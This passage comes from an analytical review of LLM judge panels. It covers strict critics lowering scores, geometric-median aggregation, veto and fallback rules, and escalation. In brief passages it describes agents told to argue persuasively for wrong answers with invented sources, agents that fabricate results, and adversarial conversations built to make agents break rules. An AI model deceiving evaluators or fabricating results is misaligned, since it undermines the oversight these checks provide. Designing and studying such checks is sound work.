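Synthesis does better in some other experiments. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), synthesized answers differed from the majority vote on 5% to 7% of questions and were right in 82% to 86% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, the synthesis was right although every original attempt was wrong, which is impossible with selection alone. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), most of the benefit came from selection. A judge that read complete solution attempts solved seven more puzzles than a majority vote, and allowing synthesis added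 one more.

The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. A model can combine its sources clumsily and still get a mathematical answer right, but an essay blended from several others can lose the coherence that made one of them good.

The number of correct candidate answers also matters. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model read several candidate answers and wrote a final one. When exactly one candidate was right, the model was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for voting. When at least two were right, the model was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 96.0% for voting. When all the candidates were wrong, the model was right 15.5% of the time after reading them, compared with 27.7% when it solved the problem without seeing them. Excluding cases where every candidate was wrong, reading the candidates beats voting unless questions with at least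 two right candidates are over seven times as common as questions with exactly one.

In these experiments, the system had to pick one answer or blend several. An objection that names a specific fault allows a smaller change. In the kidney example, the developer could keep the majority's answer and add the missing warning once someone has checked the medicine's label.

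## Can one strict critic pull down the whole panel's scores?

Many panels report a score instead of choosing an answer, so a critic can change the result without winning a vote. A critic that always marks low reduces the average directly, and its arguments can also lead the other judges to lower their scores. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Consensus* that a strict judge lowered a two-member panel's scores by more than averaging alone would explain.

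### A strict judge and a lenient one

Song and colleagues gave one model two roles. They instructed the strict judge to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence to the contrary. They instructed the lenient judge to recognise strengths and give at least 3 out of 5 unless something was obviously wrong. Each judge first scored the text alone. Then, in each of four rounds, the two read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own. The panel's score was the mean of their final scores. The strict judge grades the whole text instead of listing faults, but because it starts by assuming flaws, it is close to a critic whose score counts towards the panel's.

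The texts were 600 Korean essays, each graded by two people, and 700 English news summaries from SummEval, each graded by three. The table gives averages over six models, which were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. "Error" is the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance from the human score in points, with large misses counting extra. "Ranking" is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the judges put the texts in the same order as people and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

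| Judges | Essays: mean score | Error | Ranking | Summaries: mean score | Error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 3.486 | – | – | 4.285 | – | – |
| Neutral judge alone | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.572 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.228 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.672 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient panel | 2.900 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.831 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
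| Same panel, numbers hidden | 2.767 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.667 | 0.994 | 0.368 |
| Panel of two neutral judges | 3.249 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.964 | 0.687 | 0.447 |

The panel of strict and lenient judges had a larger error than the neutral judge and ranked the texts less accurately on both tasks, and it needed ten model calls per text instead of one. The lenient judge had the smallest error but ranked the texts slightly less accurately than the neutral judge. Song and colleagues suspect that its low error partly reflects the human graders' generosity, since a judge that gives high scores will be close to high human scores even if it can't tell good texts from bad.

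### Below the midpoint

If the discussion had averaged the two roles, the panel's mean essay score would have been (2.733 + 3.572)/2 = 3.15. It was 2.90, a quarter of a point lower. On the summaries, the average of the two roles was 3.95 and the panel's mean was 3.83. The panel scored as if the strict judge held 80% of the weight on essays and 71% on summaries, although the formula gave each judge half.

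Some panels lowered their scores during the discussion. GPT-4o-mini's panel gave the essays an average of 3.08 before the judges read each other's work and 2.45 after the last round. Qwen3.5-27B's average fell from 2.76 to 2.32. Gemma 3 27B's panel stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, close to the human mean, while the gap between its two judges shrank from 0.47 to 0.08. The two Qwen3.5-9B judges started one point apart and soon agreed almost exactly, but on scores far below the human ones.

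Song and colleagues also report that the lenient instruction had only about a tenth of the strict instruction's effect. That comparison measures both effects from the human mean. The neutral judge is a better baseline, because it shows how the models score without a role. Measured from there, the strict role lowered essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient role raised them by 0.23. On summaries, the two effects were 0.26 and 0.29, so the roles were about equally strong, yet the panel still ended up below the midpoint. (The neutral judge's instructions for summaries did contain the word "strict", so this baseline may be a little low.)

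The wording of the discussion instructions may explain part of the strict judge's pull. For essays, the lenient judge was told to lower any score it had given without evidence, while the strict judge was only allowed to raise a score it had set too low. For summaries, both judges were told to make these changes, and the panel's score fell only half as far below the midpoint. Two tasks aren't enough to establish the cause, but a developer could easily test it by changing a few words in the instructions.

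### Numbers, roles and models

One suspected cause was anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number seen earlier. To test this, Song and colleagues removed every number from the messages the judges exchanged. The essay scores fell further, from 2.900 to 2.767, and the final gap between the judges roughly doubled. The strict judge's written criticism was evidently enough to keep scores low without its numbers. Seeing the lenient judge's higher numbers may have restrained the strict judge.

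When both judges had neutral instructions, the panel's error was close to that of a single judge. Song and colleagues conclude that the opposed roles caused most of the harm and discussion caused little. The errors support this conclusion better than the rankings do. On essays, the neutral panel's ranking score fell from 0.504 to 0.451, about two-thirds of the drop to 0.424 in the panel with opposed roles, so discussion alone may have caused much of the decline.

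Assigning the roles to different models didn't remove the problem. With Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma 3 27B as the lenient one, the essay error was 1.143. When the two models swapped roles, it was 0.746. Qwen3.5-9B was also much less accurate than Gemma when each played the strict role alone (errors of 1.055 and 0.584), so the choice of model matters for a strict judge. None of the four pairings was more accurate than Gemma 3 27B alone as a neutral judge (0.528).

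These results can be reconciled with DEBATE, in which a harsher critic improved agreement with human scores on SummEval. DEBATE's Critic only gave advice, so no low score of its own entered the result. DEBATE also used only correlations in its evaluation, and these don't change when every score drops by the same amount, so they couldn't have shown that a panel was uniformly too strict.

### Can recentring repair the scores?

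If a judge consistently scores too low, a developer can *recentre* its scores by measuring the average difference between the judge and human graders on a labelled sample, then adding that difference to every score. This would raise the strict judge's essay scores by 3.486 − 2.733 = 0.753. Recentring can correct the level of the scores, but it doesn't change how the judge ranks the texts.

The strict judge alone ranked the essays almost as well as the neutral judge (0.499 against 0.504, a difference that could easily be chance), but the panel ranked them less well (0.424). This suggests that recentring might correct the scores of a strict judge working alone, but couldn't fix a panel's ranking once discussion has made it worse. This is an inference from the tables, since Song and colleagues didn't test recentring or check whether the strict judge's lead over the panel was statistically significant.

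How much recentring helps depends on the model. The square of the error equals the square of the average shift plus the square of the scatter, so removing the shift leaves the scatter. GPT-4o-mini's panel had an error of 1.207 on essays and scored them 1.04 points too low on average. Recentring would leave an error of about √(1.207² − 1.04²) = 0.61, still more than the neutral judge's 0.518, and the ranking score would stay at 0.315, compared with the neutral judge's 0.516. Recentring would work well for Qwen3.5-27B, whose panel scored essays 1.17 points too low. It would cut the error from 1.281 to about 0.52, and the panel's ranking score was already close to the neutral judge's (0.527 against 0.534).

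All six panels ranked essays worse than their strict judge did alone, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B account for nearly three-quarters of the average loss. Two of the six ranked summaries better than their strict judge did. So a developer needs to check the ranking for their particular model before relying on recentring.

A single correction also works only if the judge is equally harsh on every text. The judge can't mark down a text that deserves a 1, the lowest score, so adding 0.753 to every score would make the worst essays look better than they are.

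### The median and the breakdown point

Another way to limit a strict judge's influence is to replace the mean with a median. This wouldn't have helped Song and colleagues' panel, because the median of two scores is their mean. For larger panels, *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes the *geometric median*. The method keeps the panel of Verga and colleagues and changes only the formula that combines the scores.

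Judges often give several scores to one answer, such as accuracy and clarity, and these scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The geometric median is the point *z* that minimises

*distance(z, judge₁) + distance(z, judge₂) + ... + distance(z, judgeₙ)*

With one score per judge, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several, a computer finds it by repeated averaging. It starts from the mean, gives each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, calculates the weighted mean, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Judges far from the rest end up with little weight.

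Suppose three judges score an answer (4, 4), (5, 4) and (1, 1). The mean is (3.3, 3.0), and the geometric median is (4, 4). If a software fault turns the third judge's scores into (−1000, −1000), both coordinates of the mean drop to about −330, but the geometric median is still (4, 4).

The *breakdown point* measures this kind of resistance as the smallest share of judges whose scores must go wrong before the combined score can be pushed arbitrarily far. One judge can do this to the mean, however large the panel, while the geometric median fails only when at least half the judges go wrong. With the geometric median, a panel of three or four can therefore withstand one bad judge, and a panel of five can withstand two.

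### Is the mean's bias really unbounded?

Acharya and colleagues argue that the mean's bias is unbounded as soon as any judge sometimes fails, regardless of how many judges there are. They assume that each judge is right on average except when it fails. The bias of the mean is then

*(1/N) × sum over judges of [failure rate × (average score when failing − true score)]*

where *N* is the number of judges. To produce a bias of any chosen size *B*, their proof has one judge fail with a score *N × B / failure rate* away from the truth. In a panel of four with one judge that always fails, a bias of 2 points requires a score 8 points from the truth.

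No such score exists on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest possible distance is 4 points, so one judge in four can move the mean by at most 4/4 = 1 point, and one judge in ten by at most 0.4. The claim holds only if the system accepts values outside the scale, which a simple range check would prevent. (One point still matters, of course. It can turn a 4 into a 3.)

The experiments gave similar results. Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three from a pool of 13 open-weight models and replaced some of the panels' scores with bad ones. The errors in the last two rows were measured on HelpSteer 2, a set of chatbot answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities.

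| Bad scores | Error of the mean | Error of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros, or the true scores turned upside down | Within 0.3 of the geometric median's | Within 0.3 of the mean's |
| Each quality set at random to 0 or 4, in 30% of cases | About 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Wild values centred 10 points above the truth, in 40% of cases | About 4,951 | About 9.2 |

The paper's most striking result, a 540-fold advantage for the geometric median, comes from the last row. But the geometric median's error there is still 9.2, which makes it useless on a scale 4 points long. At a failure rate of 40%, two or more of the three judges fail on 35% of the answers, and the geometric median can't withstand that many failures. A range check would have rejected almost all of the failed judges' values before they reached either formula.

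The middle row is better evidence for the method, because its bad scores all lie within the scale. In that row, the geometric median reduced the error by about 19%. When there were no bad scores, it increased the error by at most 6.4% and usually by about 1%, so using it as a precaution does little harm. The plain mean did slightly better when the added errors were random noise around the truth.

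All the bad scores in these comparisons were artificial. Acharya and colleagues also measured one natural kind of failure, in which a judge's output was unreadable and the system recorded zeros. This affected 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, where it reached 33% for the smallest model. They haven't yet shown how much the geometric median helps with natural failures.

### The critic as an outlier

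A panel loses nothing by ignoring a faulty judge that occasionally returns zeros. But a critic may be the only judge to detect a serious error in an answer, and neither formula handles this well. Suppose three ordinary judges give 4 to both a sound answer and one with a dangerous error, while a habitually harsh critic gives the sound answer a 2 and the dangerous one a 1.

| | Sound answer | Dangerous answer |
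|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary judges | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Critic | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Mean after adding 2 to the critic's scores | 4 | 3.75 |

With a pass mark of 4, both answers fail on the mean and pass on the median. Averaging allows the critic to lower every answer's score, even a good one's, while taking the median discards the critic's score even when the critic is right.

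Recentring gives the right outcome for both answers here, but only just. The dangerous error lowers the panel's score by a quarter of a point, and on a panel of ten the reduction would be only a tenth of a point.

A median also doesn't protect the panel once the critic has persuaded other judges. If two judges on a panel of four lower their scores from 4 to 2 after reading the critic's argument, the median falls to 2 and the judge still at 4 becomes the outlier. The median protects the panel only if it is calculated from scores saved before the discussion.

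### Objections as checks

The dilemma arises because the critic's score goes into the average. A developer can leave it out and use the critic's objections instead:

1. The other judges score the answer without seeing the critic's report, and the system combines their scores by mean or median.
2. The critic lists specific faults with evidence, but gives no overall score.
3. A test, a source or a separate judge confirms or refutes each fault.
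4. A confirmed fault changes the result by an amount the developer set in advance, such as the score limits Wahi proposes. A refuted one changes nothing.

In the example above, the sound answer keeps its 4 if the critic's complaints about it turn out to be false or trivial. The dangerous answer fails because of the confirmed error, no matter how many judges missed it. Harshness alone no longer changes the score, so the developer can make the critic as harsh as they like. But someone or something has to check every complaint, which can take time.

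None of the experiments above compares this arrangement with averaging. Song and colleagues did tell their lenient judge to accept only criticisms it could verify in the text, but the scores still fell. The judge may not have checked properly, or many of the criticisms may have been true. Most student essays have real flaws, and human graders allow for them when they give a 3 or a 4, so a judge that deducts points for every confirmed flaw will be stricter than they are. The check therefore has to cover how much a flaw matters as well as whether it exists.

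Running a program can settle a critic's claim that it crashes on a given input, but no test can settle whether an essay's paragraphs connect naturally. For criteria like that, a model has to weigh the critic's objection, and other models can influence its judgment.

### How peers sway a deciding agent

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence when the peers are wrong. One agent read the answers and reasons of five peers and then gave the final answer. Some peers had instructions to argue for a particular wrong option as persuasively as they could, making up sources if necessary. The experiment shows how a convincing false argument can affect the model that decides, although these peers weren't critics looking for faults.

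The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it played all six parts. The first two columns of results come from questions about gender stereotypes. In one set, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". In the other set, the text does contain the answer. The last column covers difficult science and mathematics questions.

| Misleading peers, out of five | Answer not in the text | Answer in the text | Science and mathematics |
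|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 93.5% | 53.8% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 65.9% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 49.7% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 38.8% | 19.5% |

One misleading peer made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply once misleading peers were in the majority. The reasoning model o4-mini showed the same pattern. On questions about race where the text didn't contain the answer, its accuracy fell from 98.6% with two misleading peers to 66.8% with three.

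This result may understate the influence of a lone critic with a false objection, because the peers in this test gave only one sentence of reasoning each. When Ko and colleagues let a single misleading peer write three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 percentage points on the stereotype questions whose answer was in the text, and Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points. A longer argument also contains more claims, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. But a critic will usually write more than a judge with no complaints, which could give it disproportionate influence.

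More capable peers were also more persuasive. When Qwen2.5 7B made the decision and had three misleading peers, its accuracy on exam questions from all subjects was 29.9% if the peers ran on the same model and 22.6% if they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. This complicates the advice to use a critic stronger than the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that such critics helped judges that checked their claims, but a strong critic's mistakes may also be harder to resist.

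The peers' style had a less consistent effect. When three misleading peers posed as experts or presented their case as formal logic, Qwen2.5 14B became less accurate on the exam questions, while Qwen2.5 7B was largely unaffected.

The wording of the task probably exaggerates all these effects. Ko and colleagues told the deciding agent to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reasons, so some of the lost accuracy may come from obedience to those instructions. They didn't test an agent instructed to solve the problem first or to verify its peers' responses.

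In Song and colleagues' panel, the strict judge had a stronger position than one misleading peer among five because it was half of the panel, it repeated its argument over four rounds, and the question had no answer that the lenient judge could look up. A developer can weaken that position by adding neutral judges, limiting each objection to one short statement, and hiding which model wrote it. To check whether the critic still lowers scores, the developer can have the panel grade the same human-scored texts with and without the critic, then compare the average scores and the rankings.

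## Who decides when the disagreement stays unresolved?

Weakening a strict critic's position stops it from lowering every score, but the panel may still disagree. The system then needs a *fallback rule* for cases where the panel hasn't agreed or a judge hasn't returned a usable answer. On a panel that often disagrees, this rule determines the outcome in a large share of cases.

### Fallback rules in published systems

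Paimon, the system in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, has two critics review each subtask. Each critic votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious, where Malicious means that the agent knows it has failed and has made up a result. One Malicious vote fails the subtask. One Reject vote sends it back for revision, and so do Concern votes if they make up more than half the votes. With two critics, a single Concern vote is exactly half, so it isn't enough to require revision. If the critics still demand changes after two rounds of review, the subtask fails.

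In *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026), the critic's disapproval has a much milder consequence. A planner lists steps for answering a question about industrial equipment. A simulator predicts what the first step would produce, and the critic decides whether that would be enough to answer the question. If not, the simulator and critic repeat the process with the first two steps, then the first three, and so on. If the critic never approves, the system executes the full plan. On 261 tasks, this reduced the number of executed steps from 1,061 to 623, while the average share of steps rated as accomplished rose from 0.638 to 0.706.

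The table compares these rules with four others. Two come from experiments described earlier: the debating judges of Hu and colleagues, and the ten-verdict vote in *RTLC*. Another comes from the manufacturing system whose critic can escalate a recommendation, and the last from the financial analysis system in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026). *Escalation* means passing an unresolved case to a person, a stronger model or a further test.

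| System | What happens if disagreement persists | Who holds the power | Error or cost it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debating judges (Hu and colleagues) | Majority vote after ten rounds | The larger group | Ignoring a sound objection |
| Ten-verdict vote (*RTLC*) | The first verdict wins a tie | Whichever verdict came first | Neither in particular |
| Paimon | The subtask fails | Any critic that keeps rejecting | Rejecting sound work |
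| SPIN | The full plan runs | The planner | Unnecessary steps |
| Manufacturing system | The critic can escalate | The critic, then whoever receives the case | Delay |
| Financial analysis (Vijayaraghavan and colleagues) | The user decides | The critics, then the user | Rejecting sound work, and delay |

Letting the first verdict win is neutral when all the verdicts come from the same model, as in *RTLC*. But if a developer has two different judges and always queries the same one first, that judge wins every disagreement, so the second judge adds cost without ever changing the panel's verdict.

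### How a tie-breaker gains power

If two judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they disagree in the other 32%. A third member with an equal vote decides all of those disagreements and has no effect when the first two agree.

| Third member, also independent | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 94.4% |
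| Right 80% of the time | 89.6% |
| Guesses at random | 80.0% |
| Right 20% of the time | 70.4% |

In an ordinary vote of three, each member decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. This happens less often when the other two make overlapping errors. With an error correlation of *r*, they disagree in 32% × (1 − *r*) of cases, which is about 20% at the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on MNLI.

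The third member's deciding vote causes more trouble when it always goes the same way. Suppose the third member is a critic that rejects everything. It can't reject an output alone, but the majority now accepts an output only if both ordinary judges do, which gives each of them an unintended veto. If each judge independently rejects 20% of right outputs, the panel rejects 36% of them (1 − 0.8²), nearly double the rate of either judge alone.

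A developer can measure a judge's power with a leave-one-out test, which removes that judge, recalculates every verdict by the same rule, and counts how many outcomes change. In the kidney example, where the scores were 4, 4, 5 and 1, the answer fails under the mean. Removing the critic makes it pass, but removing any other judge leaves it failing, so the critic decides this case. Under the median, the score stays at 4 whichever judge is removed, so no single judge decides the outcome.

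On a panel of three, removing one judge can leave a tie, and the result then depends on the fallback rule. Reversing the judge's vote instead avoids the tie. If the cases are labelled, the developer should also count how often the judge's vote made the verdict correct, since a critic that changes many verdicts may be the best or the worst judge on the panel.

The test can miss the influence of judges that vote alike. If two judges nearly always agree, removing one may change nothing, because the other still casts the same vote. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* added four exact copies of one judge to a panel of seven and combined the verdicts with a method that estimates each judge's reliability. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes many designed to fool judges, the copies raised the error from 0.206 to 0.286. The error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability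 and the correct answer, so the panel with copies did worse than always predicting 50%, which would score 0.25. Developers should also try removing whole groups, such as all the judges from one model family.

### The argument for a veto

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue that any critic should be able to stop work, not just vote, because a specialist may see a fault that the rest of the panel lacks the knowledge to recognise. In a vote, the panel would overrule the specialist. They compare critics to auditors, any of whom can halt a release. They also argue that an agent trying to finish a task shouldn't decide whether it is finished.

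The design draws on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which several imperfect layers of protection work well together if their holes don't line up. A planner writes acceptance criteria before the work begins, and the user approves them. One agent writes code, and separate critics check the code, the charts and the final output. The writers and critics run on models from different companies. When a critic rejects something, the same team tries again. After repeated rejections, the task goes to the user for a new plan. Policy violations go to the user immediately.

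Vijayaraghavan and colleagues have a person decide when two critics reject work for conflicting reasons. They saw no disagreement between critics in their data, because each critic checks something different, so this rule is untested.

### What 522 sessions can show

The data come from 522 sessions in which customers used the system for financial analysis.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed every critic the first time | 130 |
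| Accepted after changes demanded by the code critic | 337 |
| Accepted after changes demanded by the chart critic | 7 |
| Accepted after changes demanded by the output critic | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

The paper claims that the critics intercept over 90% of errors before the user sees them, but its counts support a slightly lower figure. Of 522 sessions, 481 (92.1%) ended without a user rejection, but in 130 of those the critics had found nothing to intercept. Critics demanded changes in 392 of the 522 sessions, and 351 of those (89.5%) ended without a rejection.

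Even the lower figure relies on two generous assumptions. It counts every objection as catching a real error, even when the critic objected to sound work and approved it on the second attempt. It also counts an output as correct if the user didn't reject it, though a user could easily accept a wrong answer that sounds confident. In a test on one accounting task, a single model gave a wrong answer in 4 of 10 attempts and sounded confident every time.

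The paper puts the overhead at 38.6%, the share of credits (the units in which the company charges customers) spent on repeat attempts in those 392 sessions. First attempts used 12,484 credits and repeats used another 7,842, an increase of 63%. The critics' first reviews appear to be counted as part of the first attempt, so the full cost of having critics is probably higher.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often critics rejected valid work, because nobody had labelled each attempt as right or wrong. They expect a wrongly rejected output to win approval eventually, but a new attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In another of their tests, a model correctly found a $40 discrepancy in some accounts, then switched to a wrong answer in 3 of 5 trials when asked to verify its work. A critic's specific objection may do less damage than a vague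 request to check again, but an agent that has to change something could easily make the same mistake.

The full system got the accounting task right in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the single model. This is encouraging, but it is only one task with few attempts. The full system also had a planner, specialised agents and automatic retries, so the test can't show how much the veto contributed.

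Paimon provides better evidence that blocking can help, because it compares versions with and without the critics. Adding them raised the share of correct simulation scripts from 72% to 95% on a thermal conductivity task and from 19% to 34% on a copper deposition task. On the first task, scripts often left out an option needed to calculate heat flow. These scripts would have run normally and returned a plausible but wrong number. The critics checked them against the software's documentation, found the omission, and sent them back.

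These percentages cover only scripts that the critics approved, so wrongly rejecting a sound script would require another attempt without lowering the figures. The critics also ran on GPT-5 while the agent writing the scripts ran on the smaller GPT-5-mini, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger model. A veto didn't prevent every error, as 4 of 30 complete runs of another simulation delivered plausible but wrong results even though critics reviewed the subtasks.

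### Three critics who can each say no

Some simple arithmetic shows why the unknown rate of wrongful rejection matters. Suppose each of three critics catches 70% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones, and that they err independently. If any of them can block an output, a wrong one gets through only when all three miss it:

*1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of wrong outputs blocked*

But a right output also has to satisfy all three:

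*1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of right outputs blocked*

Now suppose that one output in five is wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs.

| Rule | Wrong outputs blocked (of 200) | Right outputs blocked (of 800) | Share of blocked outputs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic with a veto | 140 | 80 | 36% |
| Three critics, each with a veto | 195 | 217 | 53% |
| Three critics, two must object | 157 | 22 | 12.5% |

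When any of the three critics can veto an output, over half of the blocked outputs are right. This rule makes 222 mistakes (217 right outputs blocked and 5 wrong ones accepted), compared with 200 for accepting everything and 66 for requiring two critics to object. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the veto rule is worse than having no critics. It becomes better than requiring two objections when accepting a wrong output does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose or a regulatory filing but not for a draft email.

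Adding specialists makes the problem worse because each new critic adds its own wrongful rejections. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues count it as an advantage that a developer can add critics without changing the existing ones, but ten critics like these would block 65% of correct outputs. To keep the total for three critics at 10%, each could wrongly reject no more than about 3.5% of correct outputs.

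Real critics make some of the same mistakes, so both percentages are closer to those of a single critic. The veto then does less harm, but the extra critics also catch less.

Retries help the veto considerably. If a writer can try again after every rejection, and each attempt independently has the same 20% chance of being wrong, more than 99% of the outputs that pass all three critics are right. This takes 1.7 attempts on average. A wrongful rejection then adds time and expense, but the writer can still produce a correct answer. The result depends on the attempts being independent, but a writer that misunderstands a task will often repeat its mistake.

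### Voting again and recording dissent

Judges who disagree can also be asked to reconsider only the points on which they differ. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system that does this when testing AI agents. The system puts an agent through a conversation designed to make it break its rules, for example by having a user invent a company policy. Three judges with different personas (rigorous, lenient and contrarian) then read the whole conversation. They score the agent from 0 to 10 on qualities such as safety and resistance to manipulation, and cite the turns that support each score. The contrarian, which searches for hidden weaknesses, is close to a critic.

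For each quality, the system calculates the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, it can follow one of three procedures:

- *Independent*: keep the original scores.
- *Delphi*, named after a method of questioning experts in rounds: each judge reads the others' reasoning and scores that quality again.
- *Debate*: the judges discuss and rescore it, possibly several times.

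The system then takes the median, together with a confidence value:

*confidence = 1 − (highest score − lowest score) / 10*

It also records dissent if any judge's score is more than a set amount below the median. A score far above the others triggers no such record, so the rule specifically protects objections.

Suppose the judges score an agent's safety at 8, 7 and 3. The median is 7, the confidence is 0.5, and the system records the 3 as dissent, which serves as a warning. If the developer has chosen Delphi, the third judge reads the others' reasoning, votes again, and might raise its score to 6. The median would still be 7, but the confidence would rise to 0.8 and, if the dissent threshold is 2 points, the system would no longer record any dissent.

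This happens because the formulas use the scores after the second vote. Bousetouane says the aim is to expose disagreement and preserve it where the agent's behaviour remains ambiguous, not to force the judges to agree. To do that reliably, the system would also have to calculate dissent from the first scores. The confidence value measures only how closely the judges agree, so three judges who all miss the same fault receive the maximum confidence of 1.

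None of Bousetouane's three research questions for the experiments is about re-voting, so it remains open whether a second vote makes the scores more accurate.

### Calling another judge only when it helps

A developer can also call the third judge only when the first two disagree. With the two 80% judges, this produces the same verdicts as a full panel of three and averages 2.32 calls per case instead of 3. The developer could put the saved compute toward a stronger third judge.

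But the two judges sometimes agree on a wrong verdict. This happens in 4% of cases, and those cases never reach the third judge, so even a perfect third judge can't raise accuracy above 96%. If the first two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the limit falls to about 90%. Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts would at least show how often both judges are wrong.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* proposes choosing judges by the type of case as well. It starts with a small labelled sample and measures how much each extra judge would reduce the panel's error, given the judges already on it:

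*benefit = error without the judge − error with the judge*

The method adds a judge to the panel for every case if its benefit, minus a penalty for its cost, exceeds a threshold. If a judge helps with only one type of case, the method assigns it only those cases, and it drops a judge that adds nothing new. It stops adding judges when none of the remaining ones pass the threshold.

| Test | All seven judges, simple combination | Best method using all seven | Selected judges | Average calls with selected judges |
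|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.212 | 0.180 | 0.188 | 3.5 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.129 | 0.107 | 0.109 | 2.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 1.8 |

(The figures in the middle three columns are errors, so lower is better.)

On the first two tests, the selected judges came close to the best result with at most half as many calls. On RewardBench, using all seven judges was clearly more accurate. Calling the next judge only when the current one was unsure took 2.5 calls on LLMBar and had an error of 0.211, so knowing the type of case was more useful there than knowing that a judge was unsure.

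The LLMBar result may be hard to reproduce in practice, because the method chose judges using the dataset's own labels for items written to fool judges, and a real system has no such labels. The paper rules out using the correct answer to choose a judge. It allows disagreement among the judges already called as a signal, but its LLMBar results don't show how well disagreement would work in place of the labels. The choices were also unstable. Across ten random splits of the data, the most frequent pairings of a judge with a type of LLMBar case appeared in only five or six. None of the judges was an assigned critic, though the same method could show which cases need one.

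### Safeguards and their costs

Requiring evidence is the simplest limit on a veto. A critic may raise any concern, but it can block an output only by citing something another judge can check. Paimon has a partial version of this rule, since a lone Concern can't stop the work. Under this rule, a real fault gets through when the critic suspects it but can't prove it. In an example from Paimon's instructions, an agent reports a result without inspecting its output files. That may be only a Concern, even though the result could be badly wrong.

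A second, independent check can catch objections that cite evidence but are mistaken. Suppose a checker reviews every output the three critics above block, and upholds 90% of the blocks on wrong outputs and 20% of those on right ones. Per 1,000 outputs, the number of right outputs blocked falls from 217 to 43, but wrong outputs accepted rise from 5 to 25, and the developer has to pay for 411 checks. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the critics, it will uphold more of their false objections, so a program, a comparison with a source document or a different model is a better check than another copy of the critic.

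Retries need a limit because a wrong output can eventually get through by luck. If a writer keeps submitting the same mistake to one critic, and the critic has a fresh 30% chance of missing it each time, 66% of such outputs pass within three reviews. Retries can also become expensive. In the sessions that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues studied, the 109 that needed six or more extra attempts made up 28% of the sessions with retries but used 68% of the credits spent on retries.

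The limit will sometimes stop a task that was about to succeed. In one of the same company's sessions, the system needed four attempts to extract invoice numbers from healthcare bills, and Paimon's limit of two reviews would have ended that step before it succeeded. A compromise is to change something before trying again. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues switch to a more capable model after a rejection, and Paimon clears the agent's memory and restarts the subtask once.

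A system should treat a judge's failure to answer differently from a negative verdict. Suppose each of three critics returns an unreadable report 3% of the time. If the system counts these reports as rejections, it blocks almost 9% of outputs for no reason (1 − 0.97³). If it counts them as approvals, an output can pass without being reviewed. The better rule is to record "no verdict" and ask again, then call a substitute judge or escalate if the second request fails. This adds delay and requires the developer to keep a backup available. Paimon's evaluation similarly discarded and reran attempts that failed for technical reasons.

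Escalation is the last resort, and it works best when the critics' objections are passed along too. When a Paimon subtask fails permanently after a rejection, the agent running the whole simulation receives a summary of the critics' last feedback, so it can revise the plan or try another route. That summary could omit an earlier objection that was never answered. The system by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues passes approved work upwards without its retry history. This keeps the message short but hides how much criticism the work needed before approval, although the full record is in the system's logs for later audits.

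The main drawback of escalation is the human attention it takes. If the three critics in the example above escalated everything they blocked, a person would receive 411 of every 1,000 outputs, and more than half of those would be fine. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start approving cases without reading them. Attaching the specific objection shortens each review, because the reviewer can check the disputed point instead of the whole answer.
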